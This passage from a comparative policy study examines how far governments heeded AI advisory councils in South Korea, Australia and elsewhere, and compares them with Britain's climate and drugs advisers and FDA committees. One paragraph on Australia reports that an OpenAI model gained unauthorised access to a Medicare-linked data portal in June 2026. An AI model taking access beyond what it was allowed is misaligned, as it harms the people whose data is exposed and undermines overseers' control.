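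Criticism was easier outside the committee. In May 2026, the Electronic Times, a Korean newspaper, held a round table on Lee's first year of AI policy. Park (2026) reported that the experts there thought the policies had prepared the country well but wanted the benefits to spread from large companies and memory-chip makers to smaller firms. They also called for changes to the role of the AI "control tower", Korean shorthand for the body that coordinates AI policy.

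The committee's leadership has also depended on party politics. Im Moon-young, its first full-time vice-chair under Lee, resigned in spring 2026 to run in a by-election. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, took over the job while still running the ministry that leads AI policy. For several months, he therefore headed both the committee meant to coordinate the ministries and one of those ministries. He chaired the May meeting that reviewed progress on the action plan. When Ha took over, he said issues had piled up during a "four-month leadership vacuum", according to Money Today (2026).

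There is a reasonable case for mixing ministers and experts in this way. An expert who proposes something unworkable finds out at once, and a minister who agrees to a measure in front of the President will find it hard to ignore later. Money Today describes the committee as more than an advisory body because it coordinates strategy across ministries, which volunteers reporting to one department could not do. However, the experts also share responsibility for the result. After approving a plan alongside 13 officials, they cannot easily criticize it in public. Canada's Prime Minister has taken a smaller step in the same direction by helping to set his council's agenda, but he left the decisions to ministers.

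### Australia's temporary experts

Australia began with a more conventional body, a temporary group of expert advisers. In January 2024, after a public consultation, the government concluded that voluntary commitments from AI companies were not enough to prevent harm. The industry minister, Ed Husic, then appointed 12 people to an AI Expert Group, which first met on 2 February and was to last until 30 June. It was to advise his department on mandatory "guardrails", meaning legal duties for those who build or use AI in high-risk settings.

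Most of the members listed in *New artificial intelligence expert group* (Husic, 2024) were academics in computing or law, such as Toby Walsh and Kimberlee Weatherall. Others included Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, and Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist at CSIRO, the national science agency. None represented a large technology company, which is unusual among AI advisory bodies. An industry association, the AIIA (2024), later called itself an "active participant" in the group, although Husic lists nobody as its representative.

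The results appeared that September in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). It proposed ten guardrails on testing, transparency and accountability. For example, developers would have had to test their systems before and during use and tell people how the systems worked. The paper also covered general-purpose models and gave three legal options: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law, or passing an AI act for the whole economy.

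The department said it had developed the guardrails in consultation with the experts. This is better evidence of a link than exists for most councils, but the basic idea did not come from the group. Husic had asked for options for mandatory guardrails, and the government had rejected a purely voluntary approach before the group met. The department also drew on earlier consultations and on talks with industry, academics and civil society, so it is unclear which of the ten guardrails, if any, began with the experts. Weatherall welcomed the paper, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024). The AIIA also welcomed it and urged the government to put the guardrails in place before the next election, but the government did not do so.

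### Fifteen months to appoint nobody

The government intended the expert group to lead to a permanent body that would give policymakers and regulators continuing technical and legal advice, according to the group's terms of reference, quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024).

The 2024–25 budget included money for this AI Advisory Body. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed A$21.6 million over five years for a package that also moved the National AI Centre, which works with industry, into the department. iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) gave the period as four years. Neither source separates the advisory body's share, which could have been small, so it is misleading to call it an A$21.6 million body, as news reports often have.

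The department received 275 applications and had chosen 12 nominees by February 2025, when Husic asked them for the documents needed for their appointments. The nominees then heard almost nothing for six months. Husic lost his post in May, after the election, and Tim Ayres replaced him. *AI body suddenly scrapped after 15 months spent finding experts* (Evans, 2026), published by ABC News, reported that an adviser to Ayres emailed the department on 7 August to ask when it would tell the candidates about "the minister's decision" not to go ahead. The department planned to inform all the applicants, but the minister's office told it to write only to the 12 nominees.

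The selection had cost A$188,337, including advertising, background checks and outside advice on the fairness of the process. These details come from documents that the government released after the Senate ordered it to do so on 3 February 2026. The Australian Senate's *Documents presented out of sitting* (2026) records the order and a letter of reply from Ayres dated 1 April. The public first learned that the appointments would not proceed in December 2025, when the government confirmed it in answers to written questions from senators, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025).

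The minister's office had prepared talking points for officials to use if anyone asked for an explanation. The office blamed "the rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and called it prudent to reconsider how to obtain expert advice, according to Information Age's *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it*. The speed of change is a weak reason for having no standing experts, since it also makes advice go out of date faster. The office also said the government was already hearing from people through its economic reform round tables and the Productivity Commission, an independent state body that studies economic policy.

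A change of policy fits the timing of the decision better than the speed of AI's development does, though the documents do not prove that Ayres cancelled the council for this reason. The Productivity Commission had urged the government to pause the guardrails and to pass new AI laws only as a last resort, and it estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. The government dropped the guardrails and chose to update existing laws as harms emerged. Husic had wanted the experts partly to help with a plan that his successor no longer supported.

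### An institute in place of a council

Australian ministers announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding. Ayres and Charlton wrote in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that it would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support action on risks. A government spokesperson called the institute "more dynamic and responsive" than the advisory body and said the government would no longer rely "solely" on outside experts. Britain had made much the same switch from an advisory body to a government institute in 2023.

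An institute can test a model, which 12 part-time advisers could not. But its staff work for the department, and AAP's *AI on a budget* reported that the institute would advise, not regulate. The government can keep that advice private. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released its briefing to ministers on setting up the institute, it removed passages under the legal exemptions for internal deliberation and cabinet business.

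The cancellation drew criticism from opposite directions. Walsh feared that Australia was missing its chance to regulate AI before it did harm, as it had missed its chance with social media. The opposition's industry spokesman argued in Hawke (2025), *Labor silences business and panders to unions on AI*, that companies had lost their main forum for discussing regulation with the government. The two would probably have disagreed about what the council should recommend, but both had expected it to host that debate.

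### What each government could hear

South Korea's President can hear from many experts, with his ministers there to answer. He can learn early that a plan is too slow or that two ministries are working against each other. But the experts are much less likely to issue a joint public statement that he has chosen the wrong policy, because he chairs the council that would issue it.

In 2025, Australia's ministers still had advice from the Productivity Commission on the economic cost of regulation, from business and unions at round tables, and from their own officials on safety. They had no standing group of outsiders to study the Commission's case against the guardrails and give a collective reply. A council might not have changed the decision, since Ayres could have rejected its advice, but he would have known what it advised when he decided.

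The government returned to mandatory rules a year later, after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Prime Minister's department reviewed the government's handling of the incident and made 18 recommendations. On 10 November the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all of them and promised a regulator for frontier AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly.

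These duties resemble the testing and accountability that the 2024 paper proposed, but they apply to developers of the most capable models instead of to all high-risk uses. At most, the expert group helped prepare for them. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes how Albanese had already announced national AI standards in July, along with an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate them. The incident then added pressure for reporting rules.

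A council probably would not have prevented the incident or improved the response. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had reported the breach too slowly and in the wrong way, and that the government's procedures were not designed for an event of this kind. Outside advisers would have had no power to make the company report it sooner. But the review also shows that the government lacked expertise it needed. The review's first recommendation was to exchange more information and staff with the companies that build frontier models. Those companies know their models best, but the new regulator will have to police the companies, so the government will also need experts who do not work for them.

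## Advisory bodies outside AI whose influence has been measured

Most AI advisory councils have produced too few reports to calculate a meaningful success rate. Some bodies in other fields have advised governments for much longer. Researchers have counted the outcomes of advice from Britain's Climate Change Committee, which advises on greenhouse gas emissions, and from the panels of outside experts that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines. Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs is older still, and is best known for the times ministers overruled it.

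### A climate committee with its own staff

The UK Parliament created the Climate Change Committee in the Climate Change Act 2008. The act also set an emissions target for 2050 and introduced carbon budgets, which are legal limits on the country's emissions over five years. Parliament sets each budget about 12 years before it takes effect, after the committee recommends a level. A minister who sets a different level must publish the reasons.

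*The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018) traces the idea to independent central banks, whose experts can take a longer view than politicians. Unlike a central bank, which sets interest rates itself, the committee can only make recommendations.

In 2018 the committee had eight members, and a six-member subcommittee dealt with adapting to a warmer climate. The Prime Minister appoints the chair for five years. Ministers choose the other members for their technical knowledge, and their terms do not follow the electoral cycle. The committee met once a month, mostly to discuss the content of reports.

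The climate committee differed from the AI councils mainly in its secretariat. It had about 30 staff, including economists, scientists and modellers, spent an average of £3.7 million a year, and could pay consultants to fill gaps in its expertise. Britain's AI Council had no comparable staff or budget.

The committee is funded by the government departments and devolved administrations it advises, which Averchenkova and colleagues call a clear shortcoming. Its spending fell from £4.36 million in 2010/11 to £3.47 million in 2016/17, when it gave up office space to absorb a cut. Ministers have also rejected some candidates for membership and been slow to approve others. The researchers found no sign that financial dependence had harmed the committee's work, though they described some budget negotiations as tense.

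### Targets accepted, policies refused

The table shows the committee's main advice on targets.

| Subject and year of decision | What the committee recommended | What the government and Parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 target (2008) | A cut of at least 80% from 1990 levels | Adopted it |
| First three budgets (2009) | A 34% cut by 2020, rising to 42% after a global climate deal | Adopted 34%; the expected deal did not come |
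| Fourth budget (2011) | A 50% cut by 2025; tighter limits in earlier budgets | Adopted 50%, subject to a review; left the earlier budgets alone |
| Review of the fourth budget (2014) | No change | Kept the budget |
| Fifth budget (2016) | A 57% cut by 2030, counting international shipping | Adopted 57%, without shipping |
| Sixth budget (2021) | A 78% cut by 2035, counting international aviation and shipping | Adopted it |
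| Seventh budget (2026) | An 87% cut for 2038–2042 | Adopted it |

Parliament has adopted the committee's headline figure every time. The fourth budget is the best evidence that the advice itself made a difference, because the Treasury and others opposed the recommended level. They secured a review, but it left the level unchanged. The government would probably have chosen a weaker budget if it had not had to start from the committee's figure.

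Ministers refused the recommendation on shipping in 2016. Ten years later, MPs debated regulations on international aviation and shipping together with the seventh budget, according to Westminster Brief's *Climate Change* (2026).

The seventh budget was also more divisive than the first ones. Miliband (2026), then the energy secretary, told Parliament on 2 June that the government agreed with the committee's level. The Commons approved it by 238 votes to 94 (CIBSE Journal, *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*), with the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed (Holder, 2026, *'A decisive moment'*). Whether governments adopt the committee's targets may therefore depend more in future on which party is in office.

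The committee has had much less success with its advice on how to meet the targets, which it gives in annual progress reports. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, studied the 700 recommendations in the reports from 2009 to 2020. They found government responses to 592 and classified each as an acceptance, a rejection or a non-committal reply. The government had accepted 23 percent.

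CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research, gives separate figures for the two main subjects. The government rejected 47 percent of the 484 recommendations on cutting emissions and gave a non-committal answer to 31 percent. It rejected 49 percent of the 108 recommendations on adapting to climate change and gave a non-committal answer to 24 percent.

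The government accepted hardly any of the recommendations in full, though summaries of the research differ on how few. Dudley and colleagues give the figure as 2 percent of the accepted recommendations, which would be about three. The Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* seems to give it as 2 percent of all the recommendations, or about 12.

These figures measure the government's written responses to recommendations. The government may have accepted a recommendation and then failed to act, or rejected one and adopted it years later. The study also did not examine whether the government would have acted without the advice. The 23 percent is therefore the share of recommendations the government promised to adopt, and the share it adopted because of the advice could be lower.

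They found that the government was over four times more likely to accept a recommendation on cutting emissions if it covered several sectors of the economy. On adaptation, the government was nearly five times more likely to accept a recommendation that the committee had made before. It was less likely to accept emissions advice that contained a number or a deadline, and more likely to reject advice addressed to a department without legal responsibility for climate change.

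The result on numbers and deadlines shows that acceptance rate is a flawed way to judge a council. A council could raise its rate by leaving numbers and deadlines out of its recommendations, but then nobody could tell whether the government had done what it promised. CAST sensibly advises councils to keep their recommendations short, clear and direct so that they can hold governments to account.

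The contrast between targets and policies probably has a lot to do with when the costs arrive. A limit for 2038 mostly binds future governments, while a programme to replace gas boilers needs money now. Around the time MPs approved the seventh budget, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced cuts to the energy department's capital spending to help pay for defence. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), published on the day of the vote, found credible plans for only 44 percent of the emissions cuts needed to meet Britain's international target for 2030.

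### What members of Parliament do with the advice

The committee also influences policy through Parliament. In *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) collected every mention of the committee in parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. Their earlier report counted 856 mentions across both houses, almost five times as many as for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the main international authority on climate science. The share of climate speeches that mentioned the committee rose from about 7 percent in 2010 to 13 percent in 2017.

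The researchers then read the debates on the first five carbon budgets, energy and flooding. In the carbon budget debates, every speaker who cited the committee in a direct call for action wanted to do more about climate change. Of the speakers who cited it and took a position on the government, about two-thirds were critical. Opposition politicians used its work most often. Averchenkova and colleagues concluded that the committee was mainly a trusted source of information. They found little evidence that ministers used it merely to justify decisions they had already made, the symbolic use other researchers warn about.

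This is good evidence that the committee affected debate, but weaker evidence that it affected decisions. The Labour Party accounted for about 60 percent of mentions in the Commons and was in opposition for most of the period, so some of the pattern may reflect Labour's interest in climate policy. The committee's chair, Lord Deben, made nearly 6 percent of all mentions as a member of the House of Lords. No prime minister had mentioned the committee by May 2018. Fankhauser had been a member of the committee, which the researchers disclosed.

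Averchenkova and Machani (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, extended the work to 2019–2025, using more than 1,700 parliamentary contributions. This period includes Brexit, the pandemic and growing polarisation over climate policy, so it is a harder test of whether all parties still trust the committee.

### How the duty to respond works

Ministers must respond to the Committee on Climate Change's progress reports, which they need not do for most advice. Section 37 of the act requires the energy secretary to lay before Parliament a response to "the points raised" in each report by 15 October of the same year. The minister must first consult the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland on a draft, and can extend the deadline by an order that stands unless Parliament votes it down.

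Ministers have used this power repeatedly, but only to extend the deadline by weeks or a couple of months, and Parliament has still received the responses. In 2023 they moved the deadline to 31 October and responded on the 26th. In 2024, after a change of government, Ed Miliband sent the *Government response to the Climate Change Committee's 2024 progress report to Parliament* on 17 December (Miliband, 2024). The UK Parliament's *Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period) Order* (2025) extended the deadline again the next year, and the response came out on 29 October.

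The duty follows an annual cycle. The committee publishes numbered recommendations, usually in June, and the government answers them in the autumn. The following summer, the committee publicly scores each recommendation, from "good progress" to "no progress". In 2025, for example, it asked for a comprehensive programme to replace fossil-fuel heating in public buildings. A year later it found that the existing funding scheme was ending without a successor, and scored the recommendation "no progress". It gave "good progress" to recommendations on expanding low-carbon electricity.

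The scoring is essential because a government can comply with the duty while saying very little. In its 2023 response, the government said it was "partly or fully acting" on 85 percent of the priority recommendations, but edie's *Government rubbishes CCC's recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels* noted that it was mostly citing existing commitments. In *Accelerating to net zero*, the UK Government's December 2024 response, ministers said they were already acting or partially acting on all 35 recommendations, though "partially acting" can describe almost anything. A committee with 30 staff can check such claims the next year, whereas the Pentagon's duty to report on its AI commission's advice began after the commission had closed.

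The duty to respond is also separate from the legal force of the carbon budgets. No court can order ministers to adopt the committee's policies, but campaigners can sue if the government has no adequate plan to meet a budget. The High Court ruled against the government's climate plans in 2022 and again in 2024. Ministers have more to fear from the committee's analysis because opponents can use it in court as well as in Parliament.

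### Votes on new medicines

The FDA decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, and it can ask an advisory committee for help with a difficult application. McKinsey's *FDA advisory committee outcomes* describes the process. FDA reviewers examine the application and identify the questions on which they want outside advice, typically whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular group of patients. The committee hears presentations, discusses the evidence and votes. Members normally vote at the same time, so that nobody can follow a colleague, and then explain their votes in public, but the FDA does not have to follow the result.

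These votes are much easier to compare with decisions than a report on national AI strategy is. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, used public records of the committee meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA held 759 meetings in that period, and 404 included voting questions, according to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, a trade publication report. The researchers analysed 376 of those 404 meetings. The question was whether to approve a new product in 271 of them, whether to approve a new use for an existing product in 78, and whether to take action on safety in 27.

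The FDA departed from its advisory committees' recommendations in 22 percent of the cases in Zhang's sample. Zhang told BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* that she had often heard people put the rate of agreement at more than 90 percent. In three-quarters of the disagreements, the committee had voted in favour and the agency was more restrictive. The agency was less likely to overrule a committee whose members agreed with one another.

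A later study by Daval and colleagues covered FDA drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. Craven (2023), in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*, reported that the number of meetings had fallen over the decade. The FDA approved 97 percent of the new drugs that committees had supported, but refused only 67 percent of those they had opposed.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the FDA was usually the stricter side. The samples differ, since Zhang and colleagues also included medical devices. The results may also depend on when researchers check the outcome. The FDA can reject a drug after a favourable vote and approve it two years later when the company has supplied more data, so a study that waits longer will tend to find more agreement with positive votes.

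The best-known recent disagreement between the FDA and its advisers concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. In November 2020, no committee member voted that the main trial was adequate evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it the following June, and three members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, directs the research programme that produced the later study.

### Why agreement is not the same as influence

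The 78 percent agreement rate for medicine committees can't be compared directly with the climate committee's 23 percent, because the two figures measure different things. A medicine committee usually answers one question about one product, and the agency must decide on that product anyway. The climate committee proposes dozens of new policies a year, many of which cost money that ministers have not budgeted.

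The FDA also largely chooses which cases go to a committee. If its reviewers think a drug plainly works or plainly fails, they have little reason to ask outsiders. The cases that reach a vote are therefore likely to be ones on which reasonable experts disagree, and this probably lowers the rate at which the FDA and its committees agree. If the FDA started sending easy cases to its committees, that rate would rise without the committees gaining any influence.

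Other parts of the process also raise the rate of agreement. The agency writes the questions and its reviewers present their analysis at the meeting, so the members partly see the evidence as the reviewers do. Both sides also work from the same trial results, so they might reach the same conclusion even if they never spoke.

To find attributable uptake, a researcher would need to know what the FDA's reviewers thought before the committee voted and identify when they changed their minds afterward. This might be possible for some drugs, because the briefing papers that the FDA publishes before meetings often show the reviewers' doubts. The overall rate of agreement between the agency and its committees doesn't show whether the votes changed anyone's mind. The fall in the number of meetings is a separate concern, since an agency can follow most of its committees' votes while consulting them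 less often.

### The drugs council and David Nutt

Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs has a stronger legal position than any purely advisory AI council. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, ministers must consult it before asking Parliament to ban a drug or move it between classes A, B and C, of which A carries the heaviest penalties. The council can also advise ministers without being asked. But the act does not require them to follow its advice, and they have not followed it on some of the most controversial drugs.

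Cannabis moved from class B to class C in 2004, in line with the council's advice. In 2007 the government asked the council to look at the drug again, partly because of concern about stronger varieties and mental illness. Most members wanted to leave it in class C. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, announced in May 2008 that she would return it to class B, arguing that uncertainty about the risks to young people called for caution. In February 2009 the council recommended moving ecstasy from class A to class B, and she rejected that advice too.

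The council's chair by then was David Nutt, a professor of psychopharmacology. He had already angered Smith with a journal article that compared the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding. In October 2009 a research centre published a lecture in which he criticised the decision on cannabis and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. Alan Johnson, who had replaced Smith, dismissed Nutt on 30 October, arguing that he could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Nutt's supporters replied that he had been discussing his own field as an academic, and that his unpaid post did not require him to agree with ministers.

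Two members, the chemist Les King and the pharmacist Marion Walker, resigned within days. Three more left on 10 November after the council met Johnson. Another two resigned the following spring, while the council was advising on the stimulant mephedrone. One of them, Polly Taylor, was the veterinary expert, and because the 1971 act required the council to include a vet, her departure raised doubts about whether its advice on mephedrone would be valid. The resignations caused more legal trouble than those of the three researchers who left Spain's AI council, because ministers needed a properly constituted drugs council before they could act.

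The dispute led the government to publish the Principles of Scientific Advice in March 2010. Under the principles, advisers are free to publish and discuss their research, but should make clear when they are speaking for themselves. Ministers should give advice proper consideration and publicly explain decisions that go against it. The government then added the principles to the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules of conduct for ministers, which the courts do not enforce.

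Parliament reduced the council's legal leverage the next year through the Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011. The Act removed the requirement for members from particular professions, so one resignation could no longer cast doubt on whether the council was complete. It also let ministers ban a new substance for up to a year while the council prepared full advice.

Ministers could still overrule the council under the new principles. In 2014 they banned khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, against its advice. In 2023 the council advised against bringing nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, under the 1971 act, but the government did so that November, citing antisocial behaviour as well as health. But the principles had made disagreement more orderly, and opponents could compare the government's public argument with the council's report.

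### Which lessons carry over to AI

Part of the climate committee's strength comes from having a legal target to measure the government against. Its staff can calculate how far the government's plans fall short, and campaigners can sue over the shortfall. None of the governments described so far has a comparable target for AI. An AI council can complain that a ministry is doing too little about safety, but it has no agreed figure for how much would be enough. Giving it the climate committee's budget and staff would not solve this problem.

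The FDA's committees depend on the agency regularly making yes-or-no decisions. The agency must eventually answer each application, and a vote on one drug leaves little room for a vague reply. AI councils mostly comment on strategies, where a government can accept part of an idea and change the rest, as Ireland did with its observatory. Spain's AI council came closest to a yes-or-no question when it helped nominate a member of the regulator's board. Governments could ask AI councils more such questions if they had to approve particular models or uses, but most do not make such decisions.

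Climate and medicines advisers can also draw on more settled methods than AI advisers can. The climate committee can recommend a limit for 2038 because the basic physics will not change by then, and the FDA has long-established standards for clinical trials. Researchers are still working out how to test frontier AI, and an assessment can be out of date within months. This makes it harder for an AI council to agree on its advice and easier for a minister to find an expert who disagrees with it. But the drugs council had decades of research on cannabis, and ministers still overruled it. They disagreed with it partly about how much caution to apply and what message the law should send, and experiments could not settle those questions.

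Other lessons apply whatever the subject. If a government has a duty to consult a council, the council is heard before the decision. Canada's AI council had no right to be consulted, and officials apparently briefed it on the AI bill only after the minister had introduced it. A duty to respond to recommendations can work for advice on almost anything, provided the recommendations are specific and the council has staff to check the responses. Nutt's dismissal also suggests that members need clear rules on speaking in public, set before a dispute begins, particularly in AI, where many members will be researchers who publish on the subject.

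Persistence can also help AI councils, but only those that last. The climate committee could repeat its advice on shipping for years because it was established by statute and had permanent staff and members with staggered terms. Britain's AI Council closed less than two and a half years after publishing its Roadmap, and members of Spain's international council have one-year terms.

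## What separates the councils that were heeded from those that were not

The tables cover the main AI advisory councils in the seven countries, the Canadian task force, and the action plan that Matt Clifford wrote alone for Britain. "Not public" marks a fact with no known public record.

| Body | Legal basis | Money and staff | Pay | Publication right | Ministerial distance | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
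| US security commission | Statute | $5–10 million a year; full-time staff | None | Published its own reports | Reported to President and Congress | Pentagon only, after the commission closed |
| US advisory committee (NAIAC) | Statute | Staff from NIST; budget not public | Travel costs | Law requires open papers | Reaches President through Commerce Department | President, within a year; no penalty |
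| UK AI Council | None | A few officials; budget not public | None | No | Ministers in two departments | At next meeting; no need to publish |
| UK action plan | None | Not public | Not public | Not public | Technology secretary | None, but government answered |
| Canada's Advisory Council | None | Department's officials | None | No | Industry minister | None |
| Canada's task force | None | Not public | Not public | Not public; department published reports | AI minister | None |
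| Canada's National Council | None | Small team in Prime Minister's department | Not public | Not public | Prime Minister | Not public |
| Ireland's council | None | Department's officials | Travel costs at most | Not public | Cabinet committee | None |
| Spain's first standing council | Ministerial order | An official as secretary | None | No | Minister was chair | None |
| Spain's international council | Ministerial order | No extra staff costs allowed | Expenses | No | Advises minister | None |
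| South Korea's committee | Statute | Full-time vice-chair; budget not public | Not public | Not public | President is chair | Approves policy itself |
| Australia's expert group | None | Not public | Not public | Not public | Industry department | None |

| Body | Best documented uptake | Largest refusal | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US security commission | 19 recommendations in one defence act | $32 billion a year for AI research | Ended on schedule in 2021 |
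| US advisory committee (NAIAC) | Chief AI officers in agencies | Digital service academy | Exists in law; no known meeting since January 2025 |
| UK AI Council | A national AI strategy | Ten-year training programme | Ministers closed it in 2023 |
| UK action plan | New supercomputer in Edinburgh | No outright refusal | 38 of 50 commitments met by January 2026 |
| Canada's Advisory Council | Voluntary code on generative AI | Warning against regulating by type of use | Continues |
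| Canada's task force | Investment in Cohere | Competing on cheap data centres | Finished in 2026 |
| Canada's National Council | None yet | None yet | Began in October 2026 |
| Ireland's council | An AI observatory, for business | An observatory for jobs | Term ended in January 2026; future not public |
| Spain's first standing council | Nomination to regulator's board | Three members' objection to ADIA Lab | Not public |
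| Spain's international council | Not public | Not public | Last known meeting in May 2025 |
| South Korea's committee | Three-year action plan | Not public | Continues |
| Australia's expert group | Ten proposed guardrails | The same guardrails, which a later minister dropped | Ended in 2024; ministers cancelled its successor |

### How far the comparison can go

Twelve cases are too few for statistical analysis, and the features occur together. The US security commission had money, staff, draft laws and allies in Congress, so its success cannot be credited to any one of them.

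Advisers' own counts can also be generous. At a 2023 event, transcribed in FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), Eric Schmidt estimated that about two-thirds of his commission's draft legislation had entered the defence act. The commission counted 19 of its more than 80 published recommendations in the 2021 act. Schmidt may have been counting draft clauses and later acts, but he gave no list. Careful counts differ too, as when Langevin and FDD gave different totals for the cyber commission's successes in the 2021 act. Their totals differ because 27 provisions drew on 25 recommendations, according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *NDAA Enacts 25 Recommendations from the Bipartisan Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2021).

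Councils that cannot publish, such as Canada's and Spain's, may have had more influence than the second table suggests, because private advice leaves no record. A change of government, rather than design, may also explain the difference in influence between the AI Council and Clifford, since the council advised Conservative ministers and Clifford advised Labour ones.

### Staff and money

The two American bodies are the best test of what staff can do. Congress created both through defence acts, both had many members from technology companies, and neither paid its members. Wired's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021) calls the commissioners' work an "unpaid side gig", and NAIAC's members can claim only travel costs under the statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §9414*. Pay therefore can't explain why the commission achieved more.

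According to Wired, NSCAI's charter provided for 26 staff and about $5 million a year, half of what Congress had authorised for the first year. Its final report lists 44 staff besides interns, though they may not all have worked there at the same time. Of these, 29 did research and analysis, and two handled relations with Congress. NAIAC, by contrast, had to rely on NIST for support.

Schmidt said that a friend with a doctorate on commissions had warned him that most fail, because people admire the report and then nothing happens. To avoid this, his staff drafted laws. Some staff later moved into government, where they could press for the same ideas. Mark Montgomery, who ran the cyber commission, estimated that about 23 of its 25 long-term team members had moved into government. Such moves may account for a large part of a commission's influence, but that influence is very hard to trace to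 a particular recommendation.

The security commission also had a more reliable way to get its proposals enacted, through the annual defence act. Thornberry (2021), a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, noted that Congress had passed one every year for 59 years. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT had also gone through the defence act. The closest matches to NAIAC's recommendations were in an executive order, which the next president revoked on his first day in office.

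Even with 44 staff, the commission did not get its expensive or divisive proposals adopted. Congress refused the $32 billion, and in 2023 Schmidt was still asking for changes to high-skilled immigration. Staff probably helped most with ideas that few people opposed and that mainly needed drafting.

### Legal basis, publication and replies

A statute can keep a council in existence, but it does less to make the government heed its advice. NAIAC's statute exempts it from the two-year limit that otherwise applies to federal advisory committees. The statute also required a first report by 1 January 2022, but the Commerce Department did not appoint the first members until that April, and a later administration stopped convening the committee. Clifford's plan had no legal basis, but the UK government promised to act on nearly everything in it.

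Canada is the best case for examining whether publication matters, because one department ran both the Advisory Council and the task force. The council left only anonymous summaries, while the task force's reports were published in full. But the government had set the strategy's main economic goals before the task force's members wrote anything. Publication made the government's choices easier to check, but there is no sign that it made ministers more willing to follow advice. The task force also had better timing than the council, since its members wrote for a minister who was about to produce a strategy.

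The effect of a duty to respond is harder to assess because no government was strictly required to respond to any of these bodies while they were working. The UK government voluntarily responded to Clifford's plan on the day it published it. The law firm Wiggin counted 47 of the 50 recommendations as agreed. The government only partly agreed to create a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI and to use the immigration system to attract graduates of leading universities. On copyright rules for text and data mining, it pointed to a consultation.

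Many of the agreements committed ministers to very little. The department gave six recommendations on data the same answer, that it "will explore how it will take forward this recommendation". The deadlines in the reply and the later progress reports were more useful, because they let outsiders see what was late. The government also set up a unit to track the plan, and BCLP (2025), another law firm, noted that Clifford had become the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities. He could therefore still ask about progress, unlike most people who write advisory reports.

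### Ministerial distance

Being close to a minister did not guarantee that a council was heeded. The minister chaired Spain's first standing council, but three members resigned over an agreement that her ministry had signed without telling them. Ireland's council could advise a cabinet committee, but it never received a public reply to its main report.

Four members of the American cyber commission were sitting legislators, which its co-chair, Mike Gallagher, thought unusual. Congress adopted nearly half of the commission's legislative recommendations in the 2021 defence act. The AI commission had no sitting legislators and had to find sponsors for its text. This suggests that having decision-makers as members helps, though the two commissions covered different subjects, and legislators may avoid recommending what they could not pass.

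Distance from government also affects how much advisers know. After the AI Council closed, Wendy Hall, a former member, told a UK parliamentary committee that she could not say whether Britain had a functioning AI strategy. By then she was learning about policy from the press and her other advisory roles.

### Did governments follow advice they already wanted?

A rival explanation is that a council's design hardly matters. Governments may follow the advice they already want, and give money, staff and access to the advisers they intend to follow. A well-funded council would then succeed because the government already intended to follow its advice, which is also why it was well funded.

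Research on a larger group of commissions gives this view some support. Tama (2011), in *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War*, studied all 51 American national security panels that reported between 1981 and 2006. Panels were more likely to influence policy if they followed a crisis, came from the executive branch or had a narrow mandate. According to the summary of his figures in ThreatBeat's *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, governments adopted about half the recommendations of panels that the executive created in response to a crisis, the most successful type, and about 31 percent where there was no crisis.

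In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, a review forum on Tama's book, Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) describe cases in which demand for advice clearly came first. For example, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger sponsored a commission after the 1983 bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut to advance reforms he already favoured. In January 2001, the Hart-Rudman Commission warned of a catastrophic terrorist attack on the United States, but President Bush and Vice President Cheney declined to be briefed. The government created a homeland security department, based on an idea the commission had floated, only after the attacks of 11 September had increased demand for the commission's advice.

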